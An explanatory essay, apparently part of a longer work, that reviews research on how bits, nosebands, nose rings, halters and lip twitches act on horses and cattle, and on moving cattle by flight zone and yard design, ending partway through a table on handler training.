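Tuomola, Mäki-Kihniä and colleagues (2019) examined the mouths of 261 horses shortly after harness races for *Oral Lesions in the Bit Area in Finnish Trotters After a Race*. They found fresh bruises or wounds in 84 percent and rated 20 percent as severely injured. Only 2 percent had blood visible outside the mouth, and the three horses with the worst scores had no visible blood. Under Finnish guidelines, racecourse vets are to examine a horse after a race only if its mouth is bleeding, so they could miss severe injuries. Of the 51 severely injured horses, 33 raced again within two weeks, two of them the next day.

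A Swedish study of trotters found a similar rate, 88 percent, but rates in other sports are lower. In *Bit-Related Lesions in Event Horses After a Cross-Country Test* (2021), Tuomola's team reported fresh lesions in 52 percent of 208 horses, with 4 percent severe. In *Bit-related lesions in Icelandic competition horses* (2014), Björnsdóttir, Frey and colleagues found mild lesions in 36 percent of 424 horses before competition and severe ones in 8 percent. The lowest rate comes from Denmark, where *Pre-Competition Oral Findings in Danish Sport Horses and Ponies* reports ulcers inside the corners of the lips in 8 percent of 342 animals. The rates vary partly because some vets examined the animals before competition and others after, and they did not all examine the same parts of the mouth.

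The bit isn't responsible for every sore. *Assessment of Skin and Mucosa at the Equine Oral Commissures* cites a study that found ulcers in horses nobody had ridden or bitted for 11 months, though the ulcers were smaller and fewer than in ridden horses. Bit design also seems to matter. In *Risk factors for bit-related lesions in Finnish trotting horses* (2021), Tuomola's team found that horses wearing certain bits were more likely to have moderate or severe lesions, although few horses wore each type.

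Repeated injury can leave spurs of new bone on the bars. Mellor collects three studies of the jaws of dead animals:

| Domestic or working animals | Free-living or wild animals | What the researchers looked for |
|---|---|---|
| About 88% of 32 working horses | None of 28 Przewalski's horses, a wild Asian horse | Bone spurs |
| About 61% of 66 domestic horses | None of 12 feral and Przewalski's horses | Bone spurs |
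| 48% of 87 warmbloods and trotters | 7% of 68 zebras | Rough bone |

The groups may have differed in age and diet as well as in bit use, and the zebras show that some roughness develops without a bit, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Bits also wear down the first lower cheek tooth, and about six in ten of the domestic horses had this damage. Pollaris's tests on the heads of dead horses suggest how it happens. The snaffles never reached the gum in front of this tooth with a pull of one kilogram, but they often did at four kilograms, especially if the bit was too wide.

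Archaeologists look for the same wear to find out when people began using bits. The earliest proposed evidence comes from Botai in northern Kazakhstan, where people kept or hunted large numbers of horses around 3500 BCE. Some researchers see bit wear on the Botai teeth, but others have found similar marks on the teeth of wild Ice Age horses. Firmer evidence comes from graves of the Sintashta culture, east of the southern Urals, where people buried horses with chariots and bone or antler cheekpieces around 2000 BCE. The mouthpieces were probably rope or leather and have rotted away. Metal bits appeared in the Near East several centuries later. For Britain, *Champing at the Bit for Improvements* (Holmes and Brown, 2022) reports evidence of bridles from the Bronze Age and of bit damage from the Iron Age, when metal bits arrived.

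### Nosebands and spurs

A horse can escape some of the pressure by opening its mouth or putting its tongue over the bit. Some racing trainers tie the tongue down to prevent this. Many riders use a noseband, a strap around the nose and jaw, which keeps the mouth closed if it is tight enough. Doherty, Conway and McGreevy (2025), in *Using an Equine Cadaver Head to Investigate Associations Between Sub-Noseband Space*, explain that a tight noseband is a poor training tool because nothing the horse does will loosen it.

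The Fédération Equestre Internationale (FEI), which governs international horse sport, introduced a device for measuring noseband tightness on 1 May 2025. An official must be able to pass it under the noseband at the bridge of the nose, which requires a gap of at least one and a half fingers. Researchers disagree about whether this is loose enough. *Regulatory Integrity and Welfare in Horse Sport* cites a finding that mouth lesions were 34 percent less common when the gap was more than 2 centimetres. In *Reply to Henshall et al. Commentary*, MacKechnie-Guire, Clayton and colleagues (2026) answer that this is only a correlation, and that horses with no noseband had a higher risk of lesions.

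Both sides have interests in the outcome. The FEI paid for MacKechnie-Guire's noseband research. *Commentary on MacKechnie-Guire et al. Measuring Noseband Tightness* (2026) was written by eight critics, five of whom belong to a society that sells a rival gauge.

Spurs are metal attachments on the heels of the rider's boots that concentrate the pressure of the leg on a small area of the horse's side. They can break the skin if used hard. In *Should the same blood rules apply across all horse sports?*, Murray (2026) describes the rule that international showjumping adopted this year. A rider who causes bleeding now receives a recorded warning instead of automatic elimination, and two warnings within 12 months bring a fine and a month's suspension. Between 1 January and the start of September, officials issued 282 warnings and 13 suspensions. The Olympic horse sports have different rules on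 blood, and an FEI task force met in June to harmonise them but did not reach agreement.

### Riding without a bit

Mellor wants riders to replace the bit with a bitless bridle, which acts through straps on the nose and head, citing a survey of the riders of 66 horses that had made this change. When the horses wore bits, riders described 43 as "not controllable" and 33 as difficult to steer, and 20 bucked. Mellor reports that such behaviour was absent or rare after the change. Mellor also argues that bits make horses short of breath. Horses breathe only through the nose, and an open mouth lets in air that can push the soft palate up into the airway.

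The survey is weak evidence. The riders knew which bridle each horse wore, and people whose horses go well in a bit have little reason to change. Riders who give up the bit out of concern for the horse's mouth may also start to ride with lighter hands.

Eisersiö's experiment is a fairer comparison. After adjusting for other behaviour, such as looking around, the researchers found that the horses stepped back at about 10 newtons with the bit and 14 with the halter, and about half a second sooner with the bit. Without that adjustment, there was no significant difference. The horses tossed their heads, opened their mouths or otherwise resisted more often with the bit, and were inattentive more often with the halter. The bit therefore made the signal slightly more effective, probably because it was more unpleasant. But all the horses came from one riding school, and stepping back in a stable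 aisle is very different from stopping at a gallop.

Some people ride successfully with much less equipment. The Bedouin and some Native American peoples commonly rode without bits. Jones (2026) reports in *Bridleless competition gains momentum as second show sells out* that the second British Bridleless Competition sold out and drew 600 spectators. These riders presumably enter horses they already trust, so the event shows what training can achieve with suitable horses, not that any horse would be safe without a bridle. Thoroughbred and harness racing still require bits for safety reasons. In 2020 Mellor knew of no trial comparing control and safety with and without a bit in any competitive sport.

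A bitless bridle can also hurt if it is tight or the rider pulls hard. MacKechnie-Guire and colleagues cite a survey of competition horses in which mouth lesions were about as common with bitless bridles as with bits.

Defenders of the bit blame heavy hands. MacKechnie-Guire's dressage horses had no mouth lesions, although their riders used bits almost every day, and the researchers credit the riders' skill. But these horses also had regular veterinary and dental care, and all their riders competed at a high level. The race results from Finland show the effects of using bits at speed and under pressure to win.

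Mellor's deeper objection is that a horse may respond to a light rein because it remembers a painful one. If so, low rein tension would show that the earlier pain had trained the horse effectively. This is consistent with learning theory, but a horse could also learn to respond without pain, because an aversive stimulus can be unpleasant without hurting. Comparing adult horses that all respond to a light rein can't show whether they learned through pain. That would require records of the tension their trainers used from the first lesson onward.

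### Bolting

A horse bolts when it gallops off and stops responding to its rider, usually because it is frightened, though pain can also be the cause. The rider has the same bit and knowledge as a minute earlier, but the horse now cares more about getting away than about slowing down to relieve the pressure on its mouth. The motivation explanation predicts this abrupt failure of control.

Pulling harder may make a horse harder to stop. McLean and Christensen write that a rider can increase the pressure on a rein until the horse responds, but this works only while the horse still connects slowing down with relief. A bolting horse may treat the pain in its mouth as one more thing to run from. A rider who pulls steadily on both reins also never rewards the horse for slowing. If the horse throws the rider, the pressure stops while the horse is still running, and it may bolt more readily next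 time.

There are no good figures on how often horses bolt, or whether they bolt more often with a bit. The closest evidence is Mellor's survey, in which riders reported that 23 of the 66 horses "grabbed the bit" and 29 had "hair trigger responses", but these were not reports of bolting itself.

Riding instructors commonly teach people to pull and release instead of pulling continuously, and to turn the horse in a gradually smaller circle if there is room. Bending the neck with one rein takes much less force than stopping the whole animal, and a horse has to slow down to stay on its feet in a tight turn. If the rider turns it too sharply at a gallop, it may fall. It is safer to practise stopping from a light signal while the horse is calm, and to get it used to the things most likely to frighten it.

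## The nose ring, the halter and the twitch

Cattle rarely wear bits. A farmer who needs to lead a bull usually has a metal ring put through its nasal septum, the wall between the nostrils, when the bull is about nine months to a year old. The ring goes through the soft tissue in front of the cartilage, and the wound has to heal before anyone pulls on the ring.

### How a ring controls a bull

Unlike a curb bit, a nose ring has no lever to multiply the pull of the rope, but it concentrates that pull on a small patch of very sensitive tissue. If the ring touches 0.8 square centimetres of the septum, a handler who pulls with 50 newtons, the weight of 5 kilograms, applies about 6 kilograms per square centimetre. Horses flinched at roughly that pressure from a probe over the jaw joint. The contact area is a guess and cattle may differ from horses, but a person can clearly hurt a bull with one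 arm. The bull relieves the pressure by stepping towards the pull, and the handler then slackens the rope. This is negative reinforcement again, and a bull that learned to lead in a halter as a calf already knows most of the lesson.

A rope can only pull, so if the bull walks at the handler, the rope goes slack and the ring stops working. Many handlers clip a staff, a stiff pole, to the ring so they can push the bull's nose away as well as pull it. The staff wouldn't stop a determined bull by force, because the bull is far stronger than the handler.

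Careful handlers also put a halter on the bull and lead it mostly by that. This keeps the bull from getting used to a constant pull on its nose and gives the handler a second hold if the ring fails. They tie a bull up by a halter or neck chain, never by the ring alone, because only a strip of soft tissue would hold it if it took fright and pulled back. If the ring tears out, the bull is loose, hurt and frightened, and it has learned that a hard enough pull ends the pressure. A badly torn septum may never hold another ring.

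A bull can also ignore the ring without tearing it. Like a bolting horse, a bull intent on attacking someone may not respond to pain that would normally turn it. This is one reason bulls still kill experienced handlers.

### Nose ropes since Mesopotamia

Nose rings are among the oldest known devices for controlling large animals. The Standard of Ur, a decorated box made around 2500 BCE in what is now southern Iraq, shows them on cattle and on the donkey-like animals pulling war wagons. A line to a single ring can slow an animal but steers it badly. In the Near East, drivers switched to bits during the second millennium BCE, as fast horse-drawn chariots spread.

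Mesopotamian carvings show gods holding a rod and ring, for example at the top of the stone pillar carved with Hammurabi's laws. Some scholars think these represent a staff and a nose rope, while others see a measuring rod and a coil of measuring line. A later carving, from about 670 BCE, is easier to interpret. It shows the Assyrian king Esarhaddon holding two captives by ropes fastened to their lips, an image that anyone who had led an ox would have understood. In China, a bronze wine vessel from Shanxi, made around 500 BCE in the shape of an ox, has a ring through its nose.

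In much of South and South-East Asia, farmers still thread a rope through the septum of an ox or water buffalo, tie it behind the horns or ears, and drive the animal with lines attached to the rope. Ox drivers in New England commonly use nothing in the nose and control the animals with a yoke, spoken commands and a light stick. Their oxen are usually castrated males trained since they were calves, which makes them easier to control than breeding bulls.

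### Tying up a horse with string

The halter is the simplest of these devices. It has no bit, ring or lever, and its straps lie on parts of the head much less sensitive than the gums or the septum. *Moving toward Fear-Free Husbandry and Veterinary Care for Horses* (Carroll, Sykes and Mills, 2022) places a halter and lead rope at the mild end of the range of physical restraints.

An adult horse that throws its weight backwards can often break a rope clip, a leather halter or the rail it is tied to. Many British riders tie the rope to a loop of thin string, so that the string snaps before a panicking horse injures its neck. Most horses stand quietly when tied this way, although they could break the string.

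Trainers say a horse accepts being tied because of what it learned when it was young. They fit a foal with a strong halter and either tie it to something that will not move or hold the rope themselves. The halter tightens behind the foal's ears when it pulls back and loosens when it steps forward. Eventually the foal steps forward as soon as it feels the rope tighten, so it never finds out how strong the rope is. Farmers train show calves in the same way, preferably while they are small enough to hold. Trainers also report that a horse that has broken loose once tends to try again, and some become "pullers" that nobody can safely tie up.

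This account fits learning theory and Eisersiö's finding that horses in a halter yielded to a light pull. But the claim that early lessons keep adult horses from breaking the rope comes from practitioners' experience rather than experiments. A tied horse may also stand still because it has hay and company and no reason to leave. Separating these explanations would require tying up horses with and without early lessons, giving them a reason to leave, and measuring how hard they pull on the rope.

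A tied foal learns something useful if it finds that stepping forward brings relief. But a foal that is too frightened to discover this may fight until it is exhausted, which is called flooding. Many trainers therefore teach a foal to yield to a hand-held rope before tying it to anything solid.

### The lip twitch

A twitch is a loop of rope or chain on the end of a wooden handle. The handler puts the loop round the horse's upper lip and turns the handle until the loop grips. Another type is a hinged clamp, which Horse Illustrated notes one person can use alone because it clips to the halter. Many horses with a twitch on stand still long enough for a vet to pass a stomach tube or treat a wound. The effect ends almost as soon as the handler takes the twitch off.

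People have twitched horses since ancient Greek and Roman times (Blum, Gisler and colleagues, 2024, *Investigating conditioned pain modulation in horses*), but researchers still disagree about why it works. Horse & Rider lists three explanations: distraction, pain and reduced sensitivity. If pain is the reason, the horse may stand still because moving makes its lip hurt more, or it may freeze, as many prey animals do when they can't escape. Reduced sensitivity would mean the horse's body releases its own painkillers, so it feels the vet's needle less.

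The evidence for natural painkillers began with Lagerweij, Nelis and colleagues (1984), in *The twitch in horses*. They found that horses wearing a twitch reacted less to pain and their heart rates rose less. Naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, eliminated this effect. The twitch also raised blood levels of beta-endorphin, one of the body's own opioids. The researchers concluded that the twitch works like acupuncture.

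The naloxone result is hard to explain by distraction alone, since a distracted horse should stay distracted even when its opioid receptors are blocked. But the result doesn't show that the twitch is pleasant or soothing. Horses also release beta-endorphin early in stressful events and during colic, a painful gut disorder, so the twitch may dull pain because it is painful or stressful. Schelp (2000), as described by Blum and colleagues, found that adrenaline and noradrenaline rose after twitching, as they do when an animal prepares to fight or flee.

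*Twitching in veterinary procedures* (Flakoll, Ali and Saab, 2017) compared twitching the lip with twitching the ear, in which the handler grips the ear and twists it slightly. According to Horse Illustrated, the researchers measured heart rate, cortisol in the saliva, and heart rate variability (the variation in the time between beats, which tends to fall under stress) in 12 geldings, or castrated males. During the first five minutes of a lip twitch, heart rate fell and variability rose, but both changes then reversed. Cortisol did not change significantly. With the ear twitch, heart rate and cortisol rose and variability fell, however long it lasted.

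The different effects of the two twitches suggest that the lip twitch does more than hurt the horse, at least for a few minutes. They also give handlers a practical reason to leave the ears alone and to work quickly. Charles Sturt University's *AEC SOP 6.13 Application of a nose twitch horses* bans ear twitching in teaching and research, and permits the nose twitch only when treatment is impossible without it.

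Ali, Gutwein and Heleski (2017), in *Assessing the influence of upper lip twitching in naive horses*, tried the lip twitch on horses that had never experienced it, while someone clipped the hair inside their ears. Purdue University reports that the twitched horses were calmer than the others, judging by their behaviour and heart rate. Horse & Hound (2017), apparently describing the same experiment, adds that some horses could not be clipped without a twitch, and that they showed no sign of fearing it the second time. A horse therefore doesn't have to learn to respond to a twitch, as it must with a rein or a halter rope.

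### Measuring the force and the pain

Blum and colleagues made the most detailed measurements, using 12 healthy Swiss army horses with a median weight of 570 kilograms. A handler kept a twitch on each horse for five minutes while the researchers measured how strong a stimulus to a front leg had to be before the horse reacted. They planned two sessions per horse, at least two weeks apart. In one, they gave electrical pulses near the foot and used electrodes over a shoulder muscle to record the reflex that pulls the leg away. In the other, they pressed a blunt pin one millimetre wide against the lower leg and held a slowly heating probe against the skin higher up, stopping when the horse shifted its weight, lifted the leg or stamped.

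All three thresholds rose significantly:

| Stimulus | Median threshold before the twitch | Median threshold during the twitch |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical pulses | 4.4 milliamps | 8.0 milliamps |
| Pressure from the pin | 6.0 newtons | 25 newtons |
| Heat | 47.6°C | 52°C |

The pressure and heat thresholds may have risen more than measured, because the researchers stopped at 25 newtons and 52°C to avoid injury, before some horses had reacted. The heat threshold rose by an amount similar to that found in other studies after opioid drugs. The electrical threshold peaked about four minutes after the twitch was applied, and all three thresholds fell towards their starting levels within minutes of its removal.

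The pressure and heat tests can't fully separate pain relief from immobility, because a horse frozen with fear might fail to lift its leg even though the pin hurts as much as before. The electrical test is more convincing because it measured a reflex within a quarter of a second of each pulse. The threshold for that reflex rose by a median of 88 percent. Blum and colleagues conclude that the twitch probably activates both opioid and non-opioid forms of pain control.

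The twitch required very little force. A sensor between the rope and the handle recorded 4 to 12 newtons, with a median of 7.55, about the weight of a 770-gram object. A 570-kilogram horse weighs about 740 times as much. The comparison is rough because a sensor in that position doesn't measure the whole squeeze on the lip.

Some horses would not tolerate even this. The researchers stopped five of the 22 sessions they began, each with a different horse, because the horse showed severe aversion. On their scale, this meant that it was agitated and repeatedly moved against the twitch, or was ready to rear or barge. Two of the horses did so in their first session. The other three had completed the electrical session, then fought the twitch when the researchers applied it again at least two weeks later. This looks like sensitisation, and it conflicts with Horse & Hound's report that horses did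 not come to fear the twitch. The army horses had probably worn twitches before the study, and Blum and colleagues suggest that horses chosen for demanding public duties may resist restraint more actively than most. The threshold results come only from horses that tolerated the twitch, so they may overstate how well it works on horses in general.

### How stressful a twitch is

Even the horses that accepted the twitch did not seem relaxed. Their breathing rate more than doubled, from about 12 breaths a minute to 27 or 28, although their heart rates changed little. In *Are indicators of stress and pain recognizable during lip twitch in horses?*, Kellershohn, Blum and colleagues (2025) analysed videos of ten of the same horses. In a two-minute clip, the horses moved their ears about 19 times before the twitch and 5 times during it. During the twitch, they also held their ears back for longer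 and moved their heads more. Horses that carers had rated as anxious tended to stand still with their ears back, while more easy-going horses tended to move away. Kellershohn and colleagues interpret these responses as mild stress.

In *Effect of nose twitching on the pupillary dilation*, Mascaró Triedo, Karar and colleagues (2024) measured the eyes of 14 horses awaiting surgery. When they applied the twitch to the unsedated horses, the median length of the pupil increased from 17.1 to 19.5 millimetres. Pupils widen in response to both pain and stress, and the researchers could not confirm that the twitch hurt.

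Atayde, Vidondo and colleagues (2025), in *Cortisol and heart rate response of mares during the in‐hand breeding procedure*, studied the twitch in ordinary use. Many breeders twitch a mare when a handler leads a stallion to her, because her kick can injure the stallion or the people. The researchers had each mare mated both with and without a twitch, and analysed the results for nine mares. Cortisol in the saliva rose from 0.77 to 1.20 nanograms per millilitre with the twitch, and from 0.73 to 0.99 without it. The difference was significant (p = 0.04), but it came mainly from five of the mares, and the twitch had no effect on heart rate. Atayde and colleagues call the stress minor, noting that other researchers have measured about 3 nanograms per millilitre after road transport and nearly 7 after a cross-country competition.

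The twitch made a larger difference to the mares' behaviour. They reared in 6 of 14 matings without it and in none of 18 with it, and they also walked away less. The researchers also tested hobbles, which are ropes that tie the hind legs to a belt round the neck. Eight mares accepted them with no measurable stress, but the other two panicked and could not be used. Hobbles block a kick, so a mare that fights them can injure herself and anyone nearby.

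A twitch is not always necessary. O'Brien, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy and welfare effects of different forms of physical restraint*, passed an endoscope, a thin tube with a camera, into the upper airways of 12 unsedated teaching horses. They compared a nose twitch, an ear hold, a commercial lip rope called the Stableizer and no restraint. They found no differences in how long the procedure took, how much the horses moved their heads, or their levels of cortisol and beta-endorphin. An earlier version, in the *2024 ACVIM Forum Research Abstract Program*, had reported less head movement with the twitch than with no restraint. The horses were already used to most of the restraints and the examination was brief, so the result may not apply to a nervous horse with a painful wound. Their heart rates fell as the procedure was repeated, which suggests that habituation can partly replace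 the twitch.

Distraction may contribute to the effect of a twitch, but it can't explain the naloxone results. The best current explanation is that the squeeze is unpleasant enough to trigger the horse's own pain control, which dulls other pains and often quiets the horse for about five minutes. Researchers don't yet know whether the horse experiences the squeeze as pain, frightening restraint or both.

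### What these devices multiply

By Inns's rule, a 570-kilogram horse can sustain a pull about 90 times the median force that Blum's team recorded on the twitch. Mechanical advantage can't make up for a difference that large. A twitch's handle makes the loop easier to tighten, but a nose ring and a halter don't multiply force at all.

The nose ring, the halter and the twitch allow a small force to have a large effect on the animal's behaviour. The twitch relies mostly on the sensitivity of the lip, since it works on horses that have never worn one and may even work less well on horses that have. The halter relies mostly on learning, so a loop of string can be enough until the horse learns that it can break the string. The nose ring relies on both sensitivity and learning.

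Each device works by changing what the animal is willing to do, which supports the motivation explanation. But the people who use the nose ring and the twitch inherited them, so they did not have to work out where to apply the force.

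## Moving cattle by their flight distance

Most beef cattle rarely wear a bit, nose ring or halter, all of which require someone to catch the animal first. People move these cattle by walking toward them, which works because cattle keep a certain distance from anything that might be dangerous. The space within that distance is the flight zone, and an animal moves away when a person enters it.

### One cow and one handler

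Temple Grandin, an animal scientist at Colorado State University, wrote the best-known guide to using flight distance, *Understanding Flight Zone and Point of Balance for Low Stress Handling* (2019). When a handler walks slowly towards a cow, it first turns to face the person and watches. A few steps later the handler enters its flight zone, and the cow turns and walks away.

A cow's direction of movement depends on where the handler stands relative to her point of balance, a line at her shoulder. She moves forward if the handler is behind the line and back if the handler is in front of it. To move her forward, the handler steps into her flight zone at an angle from behind the shoulder, keeping out of the blind spot directly behind her. Once she is walking the right way, the handler steps back out, which rewards her by removing the pressure, just as slackening a rein rewards a horse. Cattle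 that learn to expect this reward stop turning to look at the handler and walk on.

If a handler moves too far inside a cow's flight distance, the cow may bolt, or turn back and run past the handler to get away. Grandin advises backing up at the first sign of a turn.

Chris Schachtschneider of Oregon State University has used the same release to load bulls into trailers where there was no handling yard. He retreated each time a bull looked at the trailer or stepped towards it. He warns against pressing harder when the animal is nearly in, although most people want to at that point.

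Cattle need no training to move away from an approaching person or object. When researchers drove a mechanical trolley at a group of bulls, the bulls moved off and kept a constant distance from it. The handler's skill lies in choosing where to stand and when to retreat.

### Walking from head to tail

To move cattle standing in single file in a race, the handler walks along the line in the opposite direction to the one they should take, close enough to be inside their flight zones. Each animal steps forward as the handler passes its shoulder, so one walk can move the whole line without anyone touching it. This works better than standing by an animal's head and prodding it forward, as beginners often do, because standing there prompts the animal to back up. To move a single animal, the handler stops just after passing its shoulder. The handler then returns outside the flight zone, because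 walking back inside it could reverse the effect.

Grandin thinks this response evolved as a way to escape predators. When a lion chasing an impala passes its shoulder, the impala runs the opposite way. She bases this explanation on watching cattle and wildlife films, so it is plausible but untested. The effect is easy to demonstrate, and Grandin (1993) has students practise it on a few cattle or sheep in a race.

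The point of balance is less fixed in the open. Ron Gill, a cattle specialist at Texas A&M University, finds that a cow in a large pen often moves forward when the handler has only just passed her eye.

A herd has its own flight zone and point of balance. The handler walks behind the herd in a zigzag, entering the flight zone when moving against the herd's direction, which speeds the cattle up, and leaving it when moving with them, which slows them down. Constant pressure may make the herd run. Grandin tells handlers not to circle the cattle or chase stragglers, because the herd's movement draws stragglers back. A handler can also sort cattle at a gate. Cattle tend to turn and come towards a person standing just outside the flight zone, and the handler can step into it to send one away.

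When cattle are moved well, they walk or trot slowly and soon go back to grazing. Excited cattle take 20 to 30 minutes to calm down, so rushing them often wastes time.

### What sets the size of the flight zone

The Government of Alberta puts the flight zone at up to 90 metres for range cows and 1.5 to 7.5 metres for cattle in feedlots, where they are fattened in pens. *New economical race and crowd pen designs*, on Grandin's website, gives up to 50 metres for range cows and 2 to 8 metres for feedlot cattle. These figures look like working estimates rather than survey results. Completely tame cattle have no flight zone, so people can walk up and touch them.

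According to *Welfare of cattle during killing for purposes other than slaughter*, a European review, flight distance depends on the animal's genes, how much contact it has had with people, and how pleasant that contact was. Zebu cattle, the humped breeds common in the tropics, generally react more strongly to handling than European breeds. Temperament also varies within breeds. *A systematic review with meta‐analysis of heritability estimates for temperament‐related traits* looked at how fast cattle leave a scale or chute, a common measure of fearfulness. Estimates of how much of the variation in this speed is due to genes ranged from 12 to 54 percent at weaning. Farmers can therefore breed calmer cattle, but progress will be slow if the lower estimates are right.

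Researchers have measured how handling affects flight distance in dairy cows by walking up to them and recording how close they can get. *Human animal relationships in Bos indicus cattle breeds* (Mota-Rojas, Whittaker and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a stranger stroked cows for three minutes at milking, and the average distance fell from 20 centimetres to 7. Rough handling increases the distance, and the effect may last. *A Review of the Effects of Stress on Dairy Cattle Behaviour* (Jurkovich, Hejel and Kovács, 2024) describes a herd whose handlers had often shouted at the cows and sometimes hit them on the way to the milking parlour. Two months after a milking robot had replaced most of this contact, the cows showed fewer signs of stress but kept as far from people as before.

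The flight zone grows when an animal is excited or when a person approaches it head-on. Sheep had a smaller flight zone in a narrow alley than in a wide one, and cattle may be similar.

Cattle also distinguish between riders and people on foot. On some western American ranches, cattle have only ever seen people on horseback. Grandin and Shivley (2015), in *How Farm Animals React and Perceive Stressful Situations*, report that such cattle may let a familiar rider come within a metre but need far more room when they first meet someone on foot. In an informal test, Grandin stood beside the horse, and the flight zone was between these two distances.

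### Grandin's yards

Grandin based her designs largely on observation. *Designing Meat Packing Plant Handling Facilities for Cattle and Hogs* draws on visits to more than 75 meat plants and feedlot shipping areas. The usual layout leads cattle from a holding pen into a round crowd pen, then through a single-file race to a squeeze chute.

The crowd pen is a half circle with a radius of about 3.5 metres. Handlers should fill it only halfway, and only when the race has room for the cattle to go straight through, and should not push them with the gate. The race then bends through 90 or 180 degrees. *Sample Designs of Cattle Races and Corrals* (2023), also on Grandin's website, gives three reasons for the curve: cattle think they are going back to where they came from, they can't see the people at the far end, and they naturally circle. Cattle must be able to see at least three body lengths ahead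 before the bend, or the race looks like a dead end.

Solid fences keep cattle from seeing people, vehicles and other distractions outside. Grandin now considers them most important around the outer edge of the yard. The inner fence can be open at the top so that a skilled handler can work the flight zone from the ground, but everyone must stay back when they aren't moving an animal. On her website, she recommends solid sides throughout for less skilled handlers.

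Floors need grooves or another non-slip surface, because cattle that lose their footing panic. Lighting should be even, without glare or sharp shadows. Cattle tend to walk from dim places towards brighter ones, but they stop at shadows, puddles and drains, possibly because they have to lower their heads to judge depth on the ground. Calm cattle point their eyes and ears at whatever bothers them, so a handler can tell what to remove.

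The squeeze chute holds an animal still for treatment with a gate that closes around the neck and, usually, sides that press against the body. Unlike the rest of the yard, it works by overpowering the animal. But the animal still has to walk in, and cattle remember what happened last time. Grandin and Shivley describe bulls that had banged their heads on the neck gate and were more likely to balk a month later, entering the stall willingly but stopping at the gate. Young heifers that people had walked quietly through the race and chute became calmer cows.

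The evidence for these features is uneven. According to Grandin, *The influence of cattle yard design on the movement of animals* (Vowles and Hollier, 1982) found that a round crowd pen and a curved race cut the time spent moving cattle by up to 50 percent. This is the most direct test of the layout, but it combined the two features, so the crowd pen may account for much of the saving. *Recommendations for the design of new, safe and efficient cattle handling systems*, from Scotland's Rural College (SRUC), also says that cattle move more slowly through straight-edged crowd pens.

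No published trial seems to have compared a curved race with a straight one while keeping everything else the same. Jongman reviewed the research for Australian sheep abattoirs in *Pilot study on design of lairage, handling and stunning facilities* and found that most design advice rests on anecdote and industry experience. Nobody had studied whether curved races or solid sides work in abattoirs. In experiments elsewhere, sheep moved faster through races with covered sides, which supports Grandin's fences, but they also moved faster through wide, straight races with a clear view of the exit, which supports her critics.

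In an experiment with Brahman cows, a zebu breed, cows wearing a mask over their eyes behaved more calmly as they entered the chute and while it held them, but their cortisol was higher. This complicates the case for blocking an animal's view, though a solid fence could still help, since the mask itself may have been stressful. The result is also another reason not to judge stress by how much an animal moves.

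### Bud Williams's alternative

Bud Williams, an American stockman who taught low-stress handling for decades, also worked by applying and releasing pressure on the flight zone. He wanted ranchers to rely more on this method and less on equipment. His best-known facility is the Bud box, a plain rectangular pen of about 12 by 20 or 14 by 20 feet, according to Canadian Food Focus. Cattle walk in, reach the closed end and turn back. The handler stands so that the easiest way past leads into the race.

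Two of Williams's followers argue against curves in *Ditch Those Curved Facilities and Tubs* (Hibbard and Locatelli, 2014). They say that a cow that wants to go back tries to reverse or turn around, and has no reason to think a bend will take her home. Calm cattle, they add, would not want to go back at all. They also argue that a solid curved wall looks like a dead end from inside, so cattle slow down and the handler has to push harder. Hibbard says that his family struggled to get cattle through a solid, curved race on their Montana ranch. They replaced it with an open, straight one made of used materials, and the cattle walked in easily.

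Hibbard and Locatelli are probably right to doubt that cattle think a curve leads home, since no experiment shows that they do. A curve could still work by hiding people at the far end. The ranch story is weak evidence against curves because Hibbard changed the race after attending one of Williams's courses, so the handling may have improved at the same time. The old race may also have lacked the clear view ahead that Grandin recommends.

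The two schools also disagree about how much skill each system needs. SDSU Extension, the advisory service of South Dakota State University, calls the Bud box cheap and simple to build but says that it requires experienced handlers, and that cattle balk or pile up when people use it badly. A teacher writing in On Pasture (2017) disagrees, saying that many students, including his wife, a novice, have succeeded on their first attempt after one demonstration. Penn State Extension says that a Bud box relies on the handler's ability to read cattle, while a round crowd pen relies on the cattle's instinct to avoid people. Grandin's website now includes a hybrid "Bud tub", in which cattle reverse direction as in a Bud box while the handler stays safely outside.

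One feedlot trial compared the two approaches using 136 newly weaned calves in four pens. Handlers moved half the calves through a round crowd pen and curved race without preparation. They got the other half used to the feedlot first, then worked them through an open-sided Bud box. Between days 19 and 95, the prepared calves gained 1.33 kilograms a day and the others 1.23. Rates of respiratory disease did not differ. The preparation or chance differences between pens could explain the whole difference in growth, since each group had only two pens.

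### Counting moos, falls and prods

An electric prod moves cattle quickly by shocking them, but it also makes them more likely to balk, fall or run out of the chute. Handlers often use it because something else is wrong, such as a shadow across the race or a person standing in front.

In the 1990s, Grandin proposed that meat plants count such failures. She watched 1,125 cattle in six plants, and 112 of them mooed or bellowed during handling and stunning. All but two did so just after something unpleasant, such as a prod, a slip, a failed stun or too much pressure from the equipment. Under the American meat industry's guidelines, which she wrote, a plant passes if no more than 3 percent of cattle moo or bellow, no more than 1 percent fall and no more than 25 percent are prodded. McDonald's began auditing its suppliers this way in 1999. By Grandin's account, only three of about 75 plants needed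 expensive new equipment, and the rest passed after repairs, better floors and lighting, and closer supervision.

These counts are simple enough for auditors to agree on, but workers may behave better while an auditor is watching. The counts also miss animals that suffer quietly. Frightened zebu cattle sometimes freeze or lie down, and repeated prodding in that state can kill them.

Plants without such pressure can be much worse. Grandin and Shivley cite a study of four Swedish slaughter plants in which 64 percent of cattle were handled in ways that suggested impaired welfare. In *Welfare of cattle at slaughter* (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020), experts for the European Food Safety Authority identified 40 hazards and attributed 39 of them at least partly to unskilled or tired staff. They also listed poor buildings among the main problems.

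### Does training handlers help?

The most detailed trial covered 382 Nellore cattle, a zebu breed, on five Brazilian ranches. The researchers recorded how the cattle reacted to the usual handling, which involved shouting, dogs and electric prods. They then taught the workers about the flight zone, banned the dogs and prods, fitted a solid panel beside the squeeze chute, filled in puddles and evened out the light.

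| Measure | Usual handling | Calm handling, altered yard |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the chute (1 = walking, 3 = running) | 1.47 | 1.25 |
| In the chute (1 = very calm, 5 = struggling to escape) | 2.32 | 1.78 |
| Leaving the chute (1 = walking, 3 = running) | 1.65 | 1.34 |
| Cortisol in the blood (nanograms per millilitre) | 47.9 | 32.5 |
| Lactate in the blood (milligrams per decilitre) | 37.1 | 32.7 |

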